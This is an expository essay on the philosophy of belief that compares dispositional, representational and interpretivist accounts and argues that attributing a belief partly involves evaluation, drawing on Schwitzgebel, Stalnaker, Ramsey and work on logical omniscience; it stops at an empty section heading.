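# Belief as Action in Relevant Circumstances, and Why Attributing a Belief Involves Evaluation

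## What we ask when we ask whether someone really believes something

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has towards whatever they take to be true. Religious creeds and political convictions are beliefs, but most beliefs are mundane, such as that there is a mug on the desk or that this is the twenty-first century. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that people often say "I believe that..." to signal either a strong, faith-like conviction or uncertainty, but the philosophical use implies neither. Philosophers have long argued about what makes it true that somebody believes something, including whether the answer depends only on facts about the believer or also on the asker's view of what matters.

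*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) describes an imaginary graduate student called Daniel, who says with complete sincerity and some passion that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He votes that way, makes a point of tipping generously and argues about it with his right-leaning uncle. Yet he defers without thinking to doctors and engineers, but not to the people who serve his food. When he tries to be nice to a busser in a diner, he is condescending. He would usually think nothing of a well-dressed man interrupting a shop assistant who was talking to a poorly dressed customer, but he would find it rude if the customers' roles were reversed. His grandmother has noticed, and she asks him whether he really believes that the working poor deserve equal respect when he doesn't act that way.

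She can ask whether he really believes what he says without accusing him of lying, since she can grant that he means every word. She may have watched him for thirty years and still find the question worth asking. What would answer it depends on what a belief is.

### Propositions, attitudes and dispositions

Daniel asserts a proposition, and his grandmother doubts that he believes it. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is true or false depending on how the world is. If Galileo said "La terra si muove" and an English speaker said "The earth moves", they would express the same proposition, so people who share no language can share a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces a long dispute over what propositions are. The logician Gottlob Frege placed them in a "third realm", neither physical nor mental, while Bertrand Russell at one point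 declared that they were nothing at all. Little of what follows depends on who was right. The letter *p* stands for any proposition.

A propositional attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. One person may hope that it will rain, another fear it and a third believe it, so they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Belief differs from desire in that someone who believes *p* when *p* is false has made a mistake, while someone who merely wants *p* to be true has not. Reports of belief have the form "S believes that *p*". The subject, here Daniel, is the person whose beliefs are in question. The attributor, here the grandmother, is the person who says or thinks that the subject believes something.

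A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. In his earlier paper *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel expresses this as a conditional: if condition C holds, then object O will enter, or is likely to enter, state S. The arrival of C is the trigger, and the entry into S is the manifestation. Dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the human example of Corina, a runner who "runs a six-minute mile" even while she is asleep. Much of believing is similar. A man who finds plaid ties hideous believes this all week, even though the thought occurs to him only when he sees one.

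Other people may not be able to see the manifestations of a belief. Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions that go with a belief into behavioural, phenomenal (having to do with conscious experience) and cognitive ones. His stock example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A person who believes this tends to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, which is a behavioural disposition. She would feel surprised if she found none, which is phenomenal, and she is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is cognitive.

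### Three kinds of account

Philosophers of most schools agree that people who believe *p* typically have dispositions like these, but they disagree about whether the dispositions are the belief itself or only signs of it.

On a representational account, to believe *p* is to have a representation of *p* stored in the mind, where it plays the role that belief plays in thinking and acting. In the Stanford entry's example, a parent, Kai, reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for days, and then mentions it to a daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. It is natural to suppose that something stayed in Kai's head and caused the remark. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this approach, took the stored item to be a sentence in an inner "language of thought"; others think it is more like a map. Storage alone does not make a belief, because people can also store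 what they merely imagine or suppose. The representation must also be ready for use in drawing conclusions and making plans. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism* (2018), specify this role using psychological generalisations about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. If they are right, the grandmother is asking what Daniel has in his head. The answer could be awkward because, as Schwitzgebel (2022) observes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, representationalists tend to say that people like Daniel believe both a proposition and its opposite, and retrieve one or the other as conditions vary.

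Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions, whatever mechanism produces them. If an alien of unknown construction settled in the United States, practised tax law, followed football and canvassed for the Democrats, many people would readily say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, without asking what is inside his skull. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. Extraverts are people who act and react in extraverted ways, and we can call them extraverts without finding a particular state in their brains. Early dispositionalists hoped to define belief through outward behaviour alone, but behaviour also depends on a person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas work. People can also hide what they believe, as a Muscovite who privately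 condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 might have done. Recent dispositionalists mostly no longer try to reduce belief to behaviour, and they count inner reactions as well as outward ones. Daniel has many of the relevant dispositions but lacks many others, so Schwitzgebel describes him as in between, meaning that it is not quite right either to say that he believes in equal respect or to deny it.

Interpretivists hold that to believe *p* is to be aptly interpretable as believing *p*. In Daniel Dennett's version, an observer takes the intentional stance, treating someone as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what that agent will do. When a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, saying "she believes a hurricane may be coming" identifies what connects these actions, which a physicist's description of her movements would miss.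 Donald Davidson imagined the harder task of working out a stranger's wholly unfamiliar language and beliefs together, from the stranger's conduct alone. Both philosophers accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a person equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, draws on recent research showing that people follow a wide variety of norms when they attribute beliefs. An interpretivist must therefore either stop treating norms as part of what belief is, or accept that the norms that are part of it vary with context.

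### What people use belief reports for

Under any of these accounts, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two purposes for reporting someone's beliefs. Suppose someone says that a lecturer believes class starts at 2 pm. Hearers learn what the lecturer would say if they asked her, much as they would from an indirect quotation. Schwitzgebel calls this the testimonial role. They also learn that she will turn up at 2 pm if she wants to attend, which he calls the predictive-explanatory role. Ordinarily, someone who would say that class starts at 2 pm also arrives at that time, so nobody needs to separate the two roles.

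In Daniel's case, the two purposes lead to different answers. If a friend asks him whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, the natural answer is yes. "Kind of" would mislead the friend, who wants to know his opinion, not his reflexes. His grandmother has the other purpose in mind, as do two custodians whom Schwitzgebel imagines gossiping behind Daniel's back. The custodians agree that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect. At sixty, after years of insecure teaching and bad bosses, Daniel himself might say that at thirty he did not, deep down, believe what he was saying.

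Schwitzgebel argues that when we talk about belief, we make the simplifying assumption that both purposes converge on one thing, what the person believes. Where that assumption fails, we have to give up some part of ordinary practice. Intellectualists treat sincere endorsement as enough for belief, while pragmatists also require matching conduct. There may also be other purposes. Westra (2023) argues in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that some belief attributions mainly convey a person's social identity, and that people use a separate concept of belief for them.

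### Two things that "context" can mean

If we say that whether Daniel believes in equal respect "depends on the context", we could mean either of two quite different things.

"Relevant circumstances" could refer to the subject's setting, meaning the circumstances in which Daniel acts, speaks or reasons. He behaves differently in an argument with his uncle, at the diner and in the department store. Or it could refer to the attribution context, meaning the circumstances, purposes and stakes of whoever is attributing the belief. The grandmother wants to know how he treats people. A campaign organiser looking for someone to defend a higher minimum wage on the radio wants to know what he will argue when challenged. Both may be considering the same man in the same settings, but have different reasons for caring which words describe which of his dispositions.

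The distinction between settings and attribution context applies even when the subject and attributor are the same person. When Daniel, at sixty, judges what he believed at thirty, the settings are from his earlier life, but the attribution context is his present one.

Philosophers mean different things when they call belief context-sensitive. Clarke argues in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* that whether someone counts as believing *p* depends on which alternative possibilities they are considering, which is a fact about the subject. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2002 that the appropriate match between a person and a belief varies with context, but he left the matter to "the ascriber's judgment", which belongs to the context of attribution. The theory of knowledge has the same ambiguity. In *Epistemic Contextualism and the Sociality of Knowledge*, Ichikawa (2021) distinguishes the "situational"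 idea that a person's circumstances affect what they know from the "linguistic" idea that the word "knows" expresses different things in different conversations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, the dominant form of contextualism about knowledge concerns the attributor's circumstances, not the subject's.

### The argument that attributing a belief involves evaluation

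We can now state an argument that would explain why the grandmother's question can stay open when she already knows so much. Philosophers still debate its conclusion. The description of Lewis-Jong and Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief* (2026) includes the question of whether people who ascribe a belief are applying an evaluative standard as well as describing. The argument has four steps.

1. To believe *p* is to be disposed to act in accordance with the truth of *p* in some range of settings.
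2. Nobody acts in accordance with *p* in every setting or draws every consequence of *p*, so an attributor has to select the settings that count.
3. The facts about the subject do not by themselves make that selection.
4. To make the selection is to endorse a standard of what matters.

Therefore, attributing a belief is partly an evaluation.

No single philosopher defends this whole argument, whose steps come from different sources. Acting in accordance with *p* means, roughly, acting in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *p* were true. In the first step, this includes reasoning as well as outward conduct, and several philosophers treat reasoning as central. Belkoniene and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2019), in *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs*, attribute to Dustin Locke the view that a believer is disposed to treat *p* as true in at least some choice situations, and quote a similar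 condition from Brian Weatherson. A convinced representationalist will reject this step, or will accept the disposition as a mark of belief but deny that it is the belief itself.

Ordinary cases show why an account of belief has to select which circumstances count. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is stingy, so he offers none to a thirsty guest and may even deny having any. No one concludes that he has lost the belief. He may also know that the fridge is packed with Budweiser without realising that Budweiser is a beer, and so fail to draw a conclusion that others would draw at once. A workable account has to excuse some lapses and count others against the believer. Belkoniene and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz ask how many choice situations are enough. Someone disposed to treat *p* as true in almost none would hardly count as believing it, and they see no obvious non-arbitrary place to set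 the threshold. They offer this difficulty as an objection to Locke, while the four-step argument uses it as a premise. The relevant-settings view is the claim that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in accordance with *p* in the settings that count.

Pérez-Navarro, Fernández Castro, González de Prado and colleagues argue for the third step in *Not Expressivist Enough* (2019). They borrow Dennett's case of Sam, an art critic who promotes his son's paintings. One observer notes that Sam never praises similar work by other artists, and concludes that he does not believe the paintings are any good. Another accepts Sam's sincere statement that they are good, and concludes that he does believe it. They argue that the two observers could agree about everything Sam has said, done and felt, and even about the state of his brain, and still disagree about what he believes. The observers apply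 different standards of attribution, meaning different rules for which of a subject's dispositions, in which settings, count towards believing.

Schwitzgebel's 2002 discussion of when to excuse a lapse contains a hint for the last step. Someone attributing a belief has to estimate how widely the person's conduct will depart from what the belief would lead one to expect, which is an empirical question. They also have to judge how much a departure in those circumstances matters. In a later paper, Schwitzgebel goes further and compares belief with personhood. Nobody has discretion over whether a coffee mug is a person, but a fetus or a hypothetical conscious robot is an open case, and people who classify it either way express a view about which similarities matter. He uses this point to recommend how philosophers should use the word "belief". Pérez-Navarro and colleagues apply a similar thought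 to individual attributions. They conclude that someone who says "Sam believes it" is partly expressing support for a standard, a position known as expressivism.

Attributing a belief is only partly a matter of evaluation, and much still depends on the facts. On Schwitzgebel's account, a person with every disposition characteristic of a belief always counts as having it, and a person with none of them never does, whatever the attributor values. The attributor evaluates how much different dispositions and settings matter, which is different from praising or blaming the person. The grandmother could decide that conduct in diners and department stores counts for more than speeches at dinner, conclude that Daniel does not believe what he says, and think no worse of him for it.

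## Acting as if a proposition were true

The first step of the argument, that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in accordance with *p*, began as an answer to an older puzzle about what changes when someone comes to believe a proposition she already understands. A skater can understand the sentence "the ice is thin", and even picture the ice giving way, without believing it. If she then comes to believe it, she still has the same proposition in mind. On David Hume's view, she has acquired a feeling. He had trouble describing it, and tried "vivacity", "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness" before settling on "belief" as its proper name. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, follows this answer through William James and Bertrand Russell, who could say little more about the feeling than Hume had.

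### From Bain to Stalnaker

The Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain explained belief in terms of conduct. He wrote in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, took up the idea in the 1870s. He held that a belief establishes a habit, or rule of action, and that two beliefs which produce the same rule are the same belief, even if they feel different. He later called pragmatism scarcely more than a corollary of Bain's definition.

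Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930 at the age of 26, objected to Hume's view of belief as a feeling. He pointed out that people have almost no feelings about the things they take for granted, which are the things they believe most firmly. In "Truth and Probability" (1926) he proposed to measure the strength of a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it. "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* says was initially inspired by his reading of Peirce, describes a chicken that refuses a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them benefits the chicken if they are poisonous and deprives it of a meal if they are not, so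 its belief is true exactly when its behaviour benefits it. Ramsey's account of beliefs that people put into words was somewhat different, because it still mentioned a feeling of belief that accompanies the words.

His friend Richard Braithwaite gave a two-part definition in the early 1930s. To believe *p* is to entertain *p* and to be disposed to act as if *p* were true. Braithwaite used "entertain" to mean only understanding a sentence that expresses *p*. The skater entertained the thought about the ice all along, and started to believe it when she acquired the disposition.

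Braithwaite's phrase "as if *p* were true" doesn't make clear which acts he had in mind. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) is more exact, saying that a person believes *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p* and her other beliefs were true. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* reports a similar, later proposal by David Hunter, in which the believer acts and reacts in ways that would achieve her goals if *p* were the case.

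### One belief, different acts

Suppose Ana believes the bakery on her street closes at noon. It is 11:40, the walk takes ten minutes and she wants a loaf for dinner, so she puts on her coat. If the bakery closes at noon, leaving now will get her the loaf. If it stayed open until six, she could finish her coffee first and still get the loaf.

If Ana has instead given up pastries, does not trust her willpower, and wants the shop to be shut by the time she walks past, she stays at the kitchen table until five past twelve. Her belief about the bakery is the same as before, but it now gives her a reason to stay in.

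Even if the woman wants a loaf, a false background belief can keep her from getting one. Suppose she wrongly thinks her kitchen clock is an hour fast. When it shows 11:40, she takes the time to be 10:40 and goes on reading, and by the time she sets off, the bakery has been shut for forty minutes. She gets no bread, although she was right about the closing time. Stalnaker's formula allows for this because it concerns what would happen if all her beliefs were true, including the one about the clock, and in that case she would have arrived in time. The example also shows that Ramsey's link between truth and success needs a qualification, since a true belief can lead to failure when someone combines it with a false one.

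A neighbour who looks through the window at 11:40 sees Ana sitting at a table. She may not want bread, may distrust her clock, or may think that the bakery closes at six. The neighbour can rule out some of these possibilities by watching for longer, but if he is free to credit Ana with any desires, however strange, he can make almost any belief fit what she does.

### The circle between belief and desire

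Roderick Chisholm objected in 1957 that we cannot say what behaviour goes with a belief without mentioning desires and other beliefs, or what behaviour goes with a desire without mentioning beliefs. Peter Geach raised the same difficulty against Gilbert Ryle in *Mental Acts*, published that year. Stalnaker's account makes the circle explicit. He defines belief in terms of desire, and he defines wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

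One reply is to define belief and desire together. David Lewis did this in 1972, using a technique Ramsey had invented for the theoretical terms of science. We collect the commonplaces that connect beliefs and desires with each other, with perception and with behaviour. We then replace every mental word with a variable and say that people have states related in those ways. A detective does something similar when he says that X, Y and Z planned the murder together, and that X lured the victim to the house, where Y and Z were waiting. His audience learns about all three at once, through their relations to one another and to things the audience already understands.

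The commonplaces have to cover the causes of beliefs as well as their effects. Stalnaker agreed, and held that what a person believes depends partly on what normally causes the state she is in. If Ana walks every morning past a sign listing the bakery's opening hours, the neighbour has a reason to credit her with a belief about closing time, and less freedom to invent odd desires for her.

Schwitzgebel replies that the circle is a problem only for someone who wants to replace all talk of belief with talk of something else, which he does not. The four-step argument doesn't depend on such a replacement either. But the circle does mean that nobody can infer a person's belief from her conduct without also assuming something about her desires and her other beliefs.

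Hacker raises a different circularity objection. He doubts that we can explain acting as if *p* were true except as acting like someone who believes *p*. He adds that people often decide to act as if *p* precisely when they do not believe it. In Stalin's Russia, for instance, it was rational to behave as if Stalin were a benevolent leader.

Stalnaker's formula partly meets both points, since it refers to what would satisfy a person's desires and does not use the phrase "as if". A man might praise Stalin in public to stay alive, but burn his letters at home and warn his children to keep quiet. His public praise fits the belief that Stalin is benevolent, but his conduct as a whole does not, because he would have no need to burn letters or warn his children if Stalin were benevolent.

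### Beliefs that never lead to action

Some beliefs seem to have no bearing on what anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an American who never travels and believes there is at least one church in Nice. Hacker imagines someone who learns that Kublai Khan was married to a Nestorian Christian and soon forgets it.

Stalnaker's formula risks attributing too many beliefs, although we might expect it to imply that these people lack the beliefs in question. Ana's walk to the bakery would get her a loaf whether or not Kublai Khan had a Nestorian wife. If we consider only errands like this, her conduct fits the proposition that he had one and the proposition that he did not equally well, even though she may never have heard of him.

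The usual reply is that dispositions concern what a person would do if the occasion arose. Someone who believes that Kublai Khan had a Nestorian wife would say so in a quiz, and the American would expect to find a church if she were ever in Nice. Hacker objects that one answer in a quiz is not a tendency. He also argues that salt is soluble even if it never dissolves, but a human disposition has to show itself regularly, so someone who is never cheerful does not have a cheerful disposition.

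He is right about the ordinary word "disposition", which we use mostly for temperament and character. Dispositionalists use it more widely, for whatever is true of a person because of how she would respond. In this sense, she can have a belief that has never been tested, just as the salt in the cellar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. But this reply works only if answering questions and drawing conclusions count as ways of acting on a belief.

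Thought experiments about people who never show what they feel or believe lead to the same conclusion. In 1963 Hilary Putnam described "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves not to wince, groan or cry out. Galen Strawson later described an equivalent for belief, the "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them in any way. The super-spartans are the easier case, because their wish to seem tough can explain their silence. The weather watchers perform no outward acts, so an account of belief in terms of outward acts implies that they believe nothing. Someone who thinks they do have beliefs presumably supposes that a weather watcher who expects rain also expects wet ground, and is surprised if the sun comes out.

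### Belief as fit with a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's 2002 account starts from inner responses like these as well as from behaviour. His central notion is the dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a belief. For the belief that the ice is thin, he quotes Ryle's list, which includes telling oneself and others that the ice is thin, skating warily, shuddering, and imagining disasters. Someone may hold this belief without having every disposition associated with it. Schwitzgebel takes the idea of a stereotype from Putnam's discussion of tigers, which stereotypically have stripes and four legs, but a white or three-legged animal can still be a tiger.

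To believe *p*, on this account, is to match the stereotype for *p* closely enough and in the right respects. Some dispositions are more central than others, but none is necessary or sufficient. Even feeling agreement when one says *p* to oneself is not enough, since people sometimes agree with sentences they do not really understand. The weather watchers count as believers because they have the inner dispositions, and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour. If they also lacked the inner dispositions, Schwitzgebel says, we would have no reason to think they believed anything.

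The account is most useful for people whose dispositions conflict. Ellen learned Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and she deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. But when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and afraid, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. She is quite sure that he smokes in some situations and quite sure that he doesn't in others, so it would be misleading to call her 60 per cent confident. Schwitzgebel would describe which dispositions she has and when they show, and he thinks this leaves no further question about what she really believes.

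To gain this flexibility, Schwitzgebel gives up any simple test for whether someone has a belief, and any single principle that explains why certain dispositions go with a certain belief. Stalnaker's formula lets us work out that someone who wants to avoid pastries will wait until the bakery shuts, even if we have never thought about such a case. Schwitzgebel observes that people can work out which dispositions go with beliefs nobody has considered, such as the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard. He attributes this ability to commonsense psychology and does not analyse it further. Perhaps people do it by reasoning roughly as Stalnaker describes, in which case each account depends on the other.

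Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are also partly normative, since they reflect how we think people should think, feel and behave as well as how they usually do. We are uneasy about Geraldine partly because she seems incoherent, and we push people like her to make up their minds. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2013) extends the account to attitudes in general and ties each attitude's stereotype to what ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. So on his view, ordinary expectations about how a believer should behave help determine what believing *p* involves, even before an attributor decides which of a particular person's dispositions matter most.

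### Different styles of believing

Two people can also fully hold the same belief while differing greatly in their dispositions. Curry's *Belief in Character Studies* (2022) takes its main example from Harper Lee's novels. In *Go Set a Watchman*, Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, openly says that black people are "still in their childhood as a people" and helps to lead a campaign against integration. Bob Ewell, the villain of the earlier book, also believes that black people are intellectually inferior to white people. Atticus believes this as fully as the crude and hateful Ewell, who shouts slurs, even though Atticus is courteous and condescending, trusts his black housekeeper and would never use a slur.

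The obvious explanation is that the two men share a belief but differ in their other attitudes, just as Ana's belief about closing time led to different acts when her desires changed. Curry notes that philosophers who regard beliefs as causes inside a cognitive system can accept this explanation in full, but he thinks a dispositionalist can accept only part of it.

One of Curry's reasons is that we would have to credit Atticus with a disposition to use slurs that never shows because he lacks the necessary desires. If we allow that, we can credit anyone with a disposition to do anything. Curry prefers to ask what would be in character. Atticus has never scolded his daughter for dating a black man, but he is the kind of man who would, so he has that disposition. To start using slurs, he would have to become a different kind of man. Curry's other reason is that the same dispositions often belong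 to several attitudes. Much of what makes it true that Atticus believes in black inferiority also makes it true that he wants segregated schools, so we cannot hold the belief fixed while we vary the desire.

Curry concludes that attributors need more than one model of a belief. A general model covers what Atticus and Ewell have in common. A model of how Atticus believes it would leave out the slurs, include his extreme politeness, and make central his worry that black voters will corrupt the political system. The two men share a belief under the general model but have different beliefs under the more specific ones. Curry holds that the appropriate model depends on the attributor's purposes.

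Curry's argument is more damaging to a single fixed stereotype than to Stalnaker's formula, which was meant to give different results for people with different desires. It threatens the formula only if Curry is right that we cannot separate what someone believes from what they want. Ana's case suggests that we often can, at least for simple beliefs about shops. Curry's view is more plausible for a belief as entangled with a person's life as Atticus's racism.

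### Stored representations and what they explain

Stalnaker, Schwitzgebel and Curry disagree about which patterns matter, but none identifies a belief with a particular item in the head. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) reports that Schwitzgebel calls this kind of account "superficial" and representational accounts "deep". In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that only a deep account can make sense of the psychology of belief.

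They first argue that a disposition alone cannot cause an action. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to go to the bakery will not get Ana out of her chair until some mental event triggers it. A dispositionalist may answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But psychologists have found no brain area or type of brain state that corresponds to each belief, so the underlying cause would have to be psychological, and the obvious candidate is a mental representation. If so, they argue, the dispositionalist has conceded that a representation, rather than the disposition, causes the action.

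They then describe a series of experiments that they think representations explain and dispositions do not:

- **Card sorting.** Jerome Bruner and colleagues (1956) found that people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the extra "not" in how the slower group represents its task.
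- **Cognitive dissonance.** Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had people turn knobs for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they had liked the task more. The proposed explanation is that a dollar was too little to justify a lie, and they found it easier to decide that the task had been fun than to think badly of themselves.
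- **Free choice.** In Jack Brehm's experiment (1956), people ranked a set of items and then chose between two that they had ranked about equally. When they ranked the items again, the one they had chosen went up and the other went down. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues (2001) found this shift even in patients with amnesia who could not form new explicit memories.
- **The sleeper effect.** People who dismiss a claim because they distrust its source may come to find it more convincing as time passes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask why a disposition would grow stronger if nobody ever exercised it.
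- **Semantic priming.** People who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word than to recognise "tree".
- **Unconscious inference.** Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 too brief for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. An unnoticed 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3, so they seem to have been following the logic of the sentence and not just associating two numbers.

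A dispositionalist can accept all these results by saying that people with the negative sorting instruction are disposed to sort slowly, and that people who got a dollar are disposed to change their minds. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this only redescribes the findings and doesn't explain where the dispositions come from. They apply the same reasoning to Geraldine, who on their account has stored both the belief that her son smokes marijuana and the belief that he does not. The conversation about her friend's daughter activates both beliefs, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Schwitzgebel included this harsh judgment because it is true to life, but his theory does not predict it.

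Semantic priming is good evidence that people store concepts in connected networks, but it does not show that a belief is a structure built from those concepts. The experiment on unconscious inference comes closer to showing this, because people use their beliefs as premises and the result suggests that they can do so using something structured like a sentence. However, the experiment tested a sentence that participants had just read rather than a conviction held for years.

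Dispositionalists can also deny that explaining a pattern is the same as saying what belief is. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2002 that he wanted to supplement representational theories, not replace them, but he has since become more critical. His *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* complains that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind works and treat a "cartoon sketch" of it as real. One objection, which he calls the problem of causal specification, concerns which representations are supposed to cause behavior. When Ana puts on her coat, the cause might be a representation that the bakery closes at noon, that it closes in twenty minutes, or that she has to leave now. If she has several of these, or builds them as she needs them, it is hard to say which one is her belief about closing time.

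Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can settle questions like this, since people should usually be quicker to use something they have stored than something they have to work out. They also reject the proposed division of labour, arguing that if representations best explain how people acquire, use and change their beliefs, we should conclude that beliefs are representations. This is persuasive if "belief" refers to whatever psychologists discover behind our conduct, as "water" turned out to refer to H₂O, but less so if we use the word mainly to keep track of how people can be expected to speak, act and react, since we could do that without knowing what lies behind their conduct.

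If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, the first step of the four-step argument is false as a statement of what belief is, but a weaker version still holds. People who believe *p* are typically disposed to act in accordance with *p* in settings where they retrieve what they have stored, and other people mostly have to rely on such conduct to find out what they believe. An attributor who focused on some settings over others would then be choosing between pieces of evidence, and there would be a fact about what the person had stored regardless of that choice.

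Knowing which representations a person has stored would not settle every question about what they believe. Schwitzgebel points out that a stored representation may play only part of the role that would make it a belief. Someone would still have to decide how much is enough. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also admit that a scientifically respectable theory of representations will often clash with ordinary judgments about who believes what. If Daniel's grandmother learned that he had stored both a belief in equal respect and its opposite, she would know more about his mind, but she would still have to decide which of the two to mention when asked what he believes.

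## Why believing does not require accepting everything that follows

When Daniel's grandmother asks whether he really believes in equal respect, she is holding him to the consequences of what he says. One consequence is that the busser at the diner deserves as much respect as a surgeon, which Daniel may never have thought about. Whether this oversight counts against him depends on how many of a proposition's consequences a person has to accept to believe it.

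On the strictest standard, a subject believes *p* only if their other beliefs and their actions cohere with every consequence of *p*. This standard is the main rival to the relevant-settings view, because an attributor who adopts it does not have to choose which settings matter. One lapse in any setting would show that the subject does not believe *p*. Hardly anyone defends the standard in this form, but people rely on something like it when they say "you can't really believe that, or you would...", and the best-known formal models of belief imply the part about beliefs.

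### Closure and its counterexamples

That half is closure. Write B*p* for "the subject believes *p*", and *p* ⊨ *q* for "*q* follows from *p*", which means that *q* is true in every possible situation in which *p* is true. Closure is then the principle:

If *p* ⊨ *q*, then B*p* → B*q*.

People often believe what follows from their other beliefs. Someone who thinks it is 8:30 pm presumably also thinks it is not yet nine. But Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, collects cases where this does not hold. Joe believes a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each, but until he does the multiplication he need not believe it holds 156 eggs. Emma thinks her car keys are nowhere in the house, but she may not have considered the second drawer of the cabinet by the front door.

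Stalnaker gives another example in *Inquiry*. William III of England believed that his country could avoid war with France. If England could avoid any war with France, it could avoid a nuclear one, but it would be strange to say that William believed this, since he had no concept of nuclear war. The example is awkward for Stalnaker's action-based account of belief. Every situation in which England can avoid war is also one in which it can avoid nuclear war, so any action that suited William's purposes in the first kind of situation also suited them in the second.

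### Why possible-worlds accounts imply closure

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed the standard formal model in 1962. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Take all the worlds that are compatible with what the subject believes and call this set W. If we treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, the subject believes *p* just in case every world in W is also in *p*:

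B*p* if and only if W ⊆ *p*.

Closure follows because, if *p* ⊨ *q*, every world in *p* is also in *q*. So if W lies inside *p*, it also lies inside *q*, and the subject believes *q*. The same reasoning covers several premises. If W lies inside both *p* and *r*, it lies inside their overlap, and therefore inside any set that contains the overlap.

The model has two further results that are even harder to accept. A necessary truth, such as a theorem of arithmetic, is true in every world, so everyone believes every theorem. And if a person's beliefs contradict each other, no world is compatible with all of them. W is then empty, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, the person believes everything. Philosophers call this group of results the problem of logical omniscience. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in the journal *Manuscrito*, distinguishes two failings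 under that name: people do not know every necessary truth, and they do not know everything that follows from their own beliefs. The second matters more here because the grandmother's question depends on it.

Stalnaker also identified propositions with sets of worlds, so he could not easily give up closure and keep the rest of his account. Hoek explains that if *q* follows from *p*, then *p* is true in exactly the same worlds as "*p* and *q*", so they are the same proposition. Anyone who believes *p* therefore believes "*p* and *q*". And surely anyone who believes a conjunction believes each part of it. If Jill thinks that tigers and zebras are striped, for example, she thinks that tigers are. So anyone who believes *p* also believes *q*. To avoid this conclusion, we have to deny either that beliefs true in the same worlds are the same belief or that people who believe a conjunction believe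 its parts.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show how assuming logical omniscience leads to wrong predictions about conduct. Moriarty has given Dr Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless he answers correctly by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that the solution is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he should look. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and implies that looking at the note would be wasted effort.

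Stalnaker replied that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are often ignorant of something about words. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives the example of a man walking around in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The man knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he lacks a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Schwarz accepts this diagnosis for some cases but not for his own bad chess. He makes a move without seeing that it lets his opponent mate him in two. If someone talked him through the sequence, he would learn nothing new, because he already knew where the bishop could go and how he would have to respond but had not put this information together.

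### Beliefs in fragments

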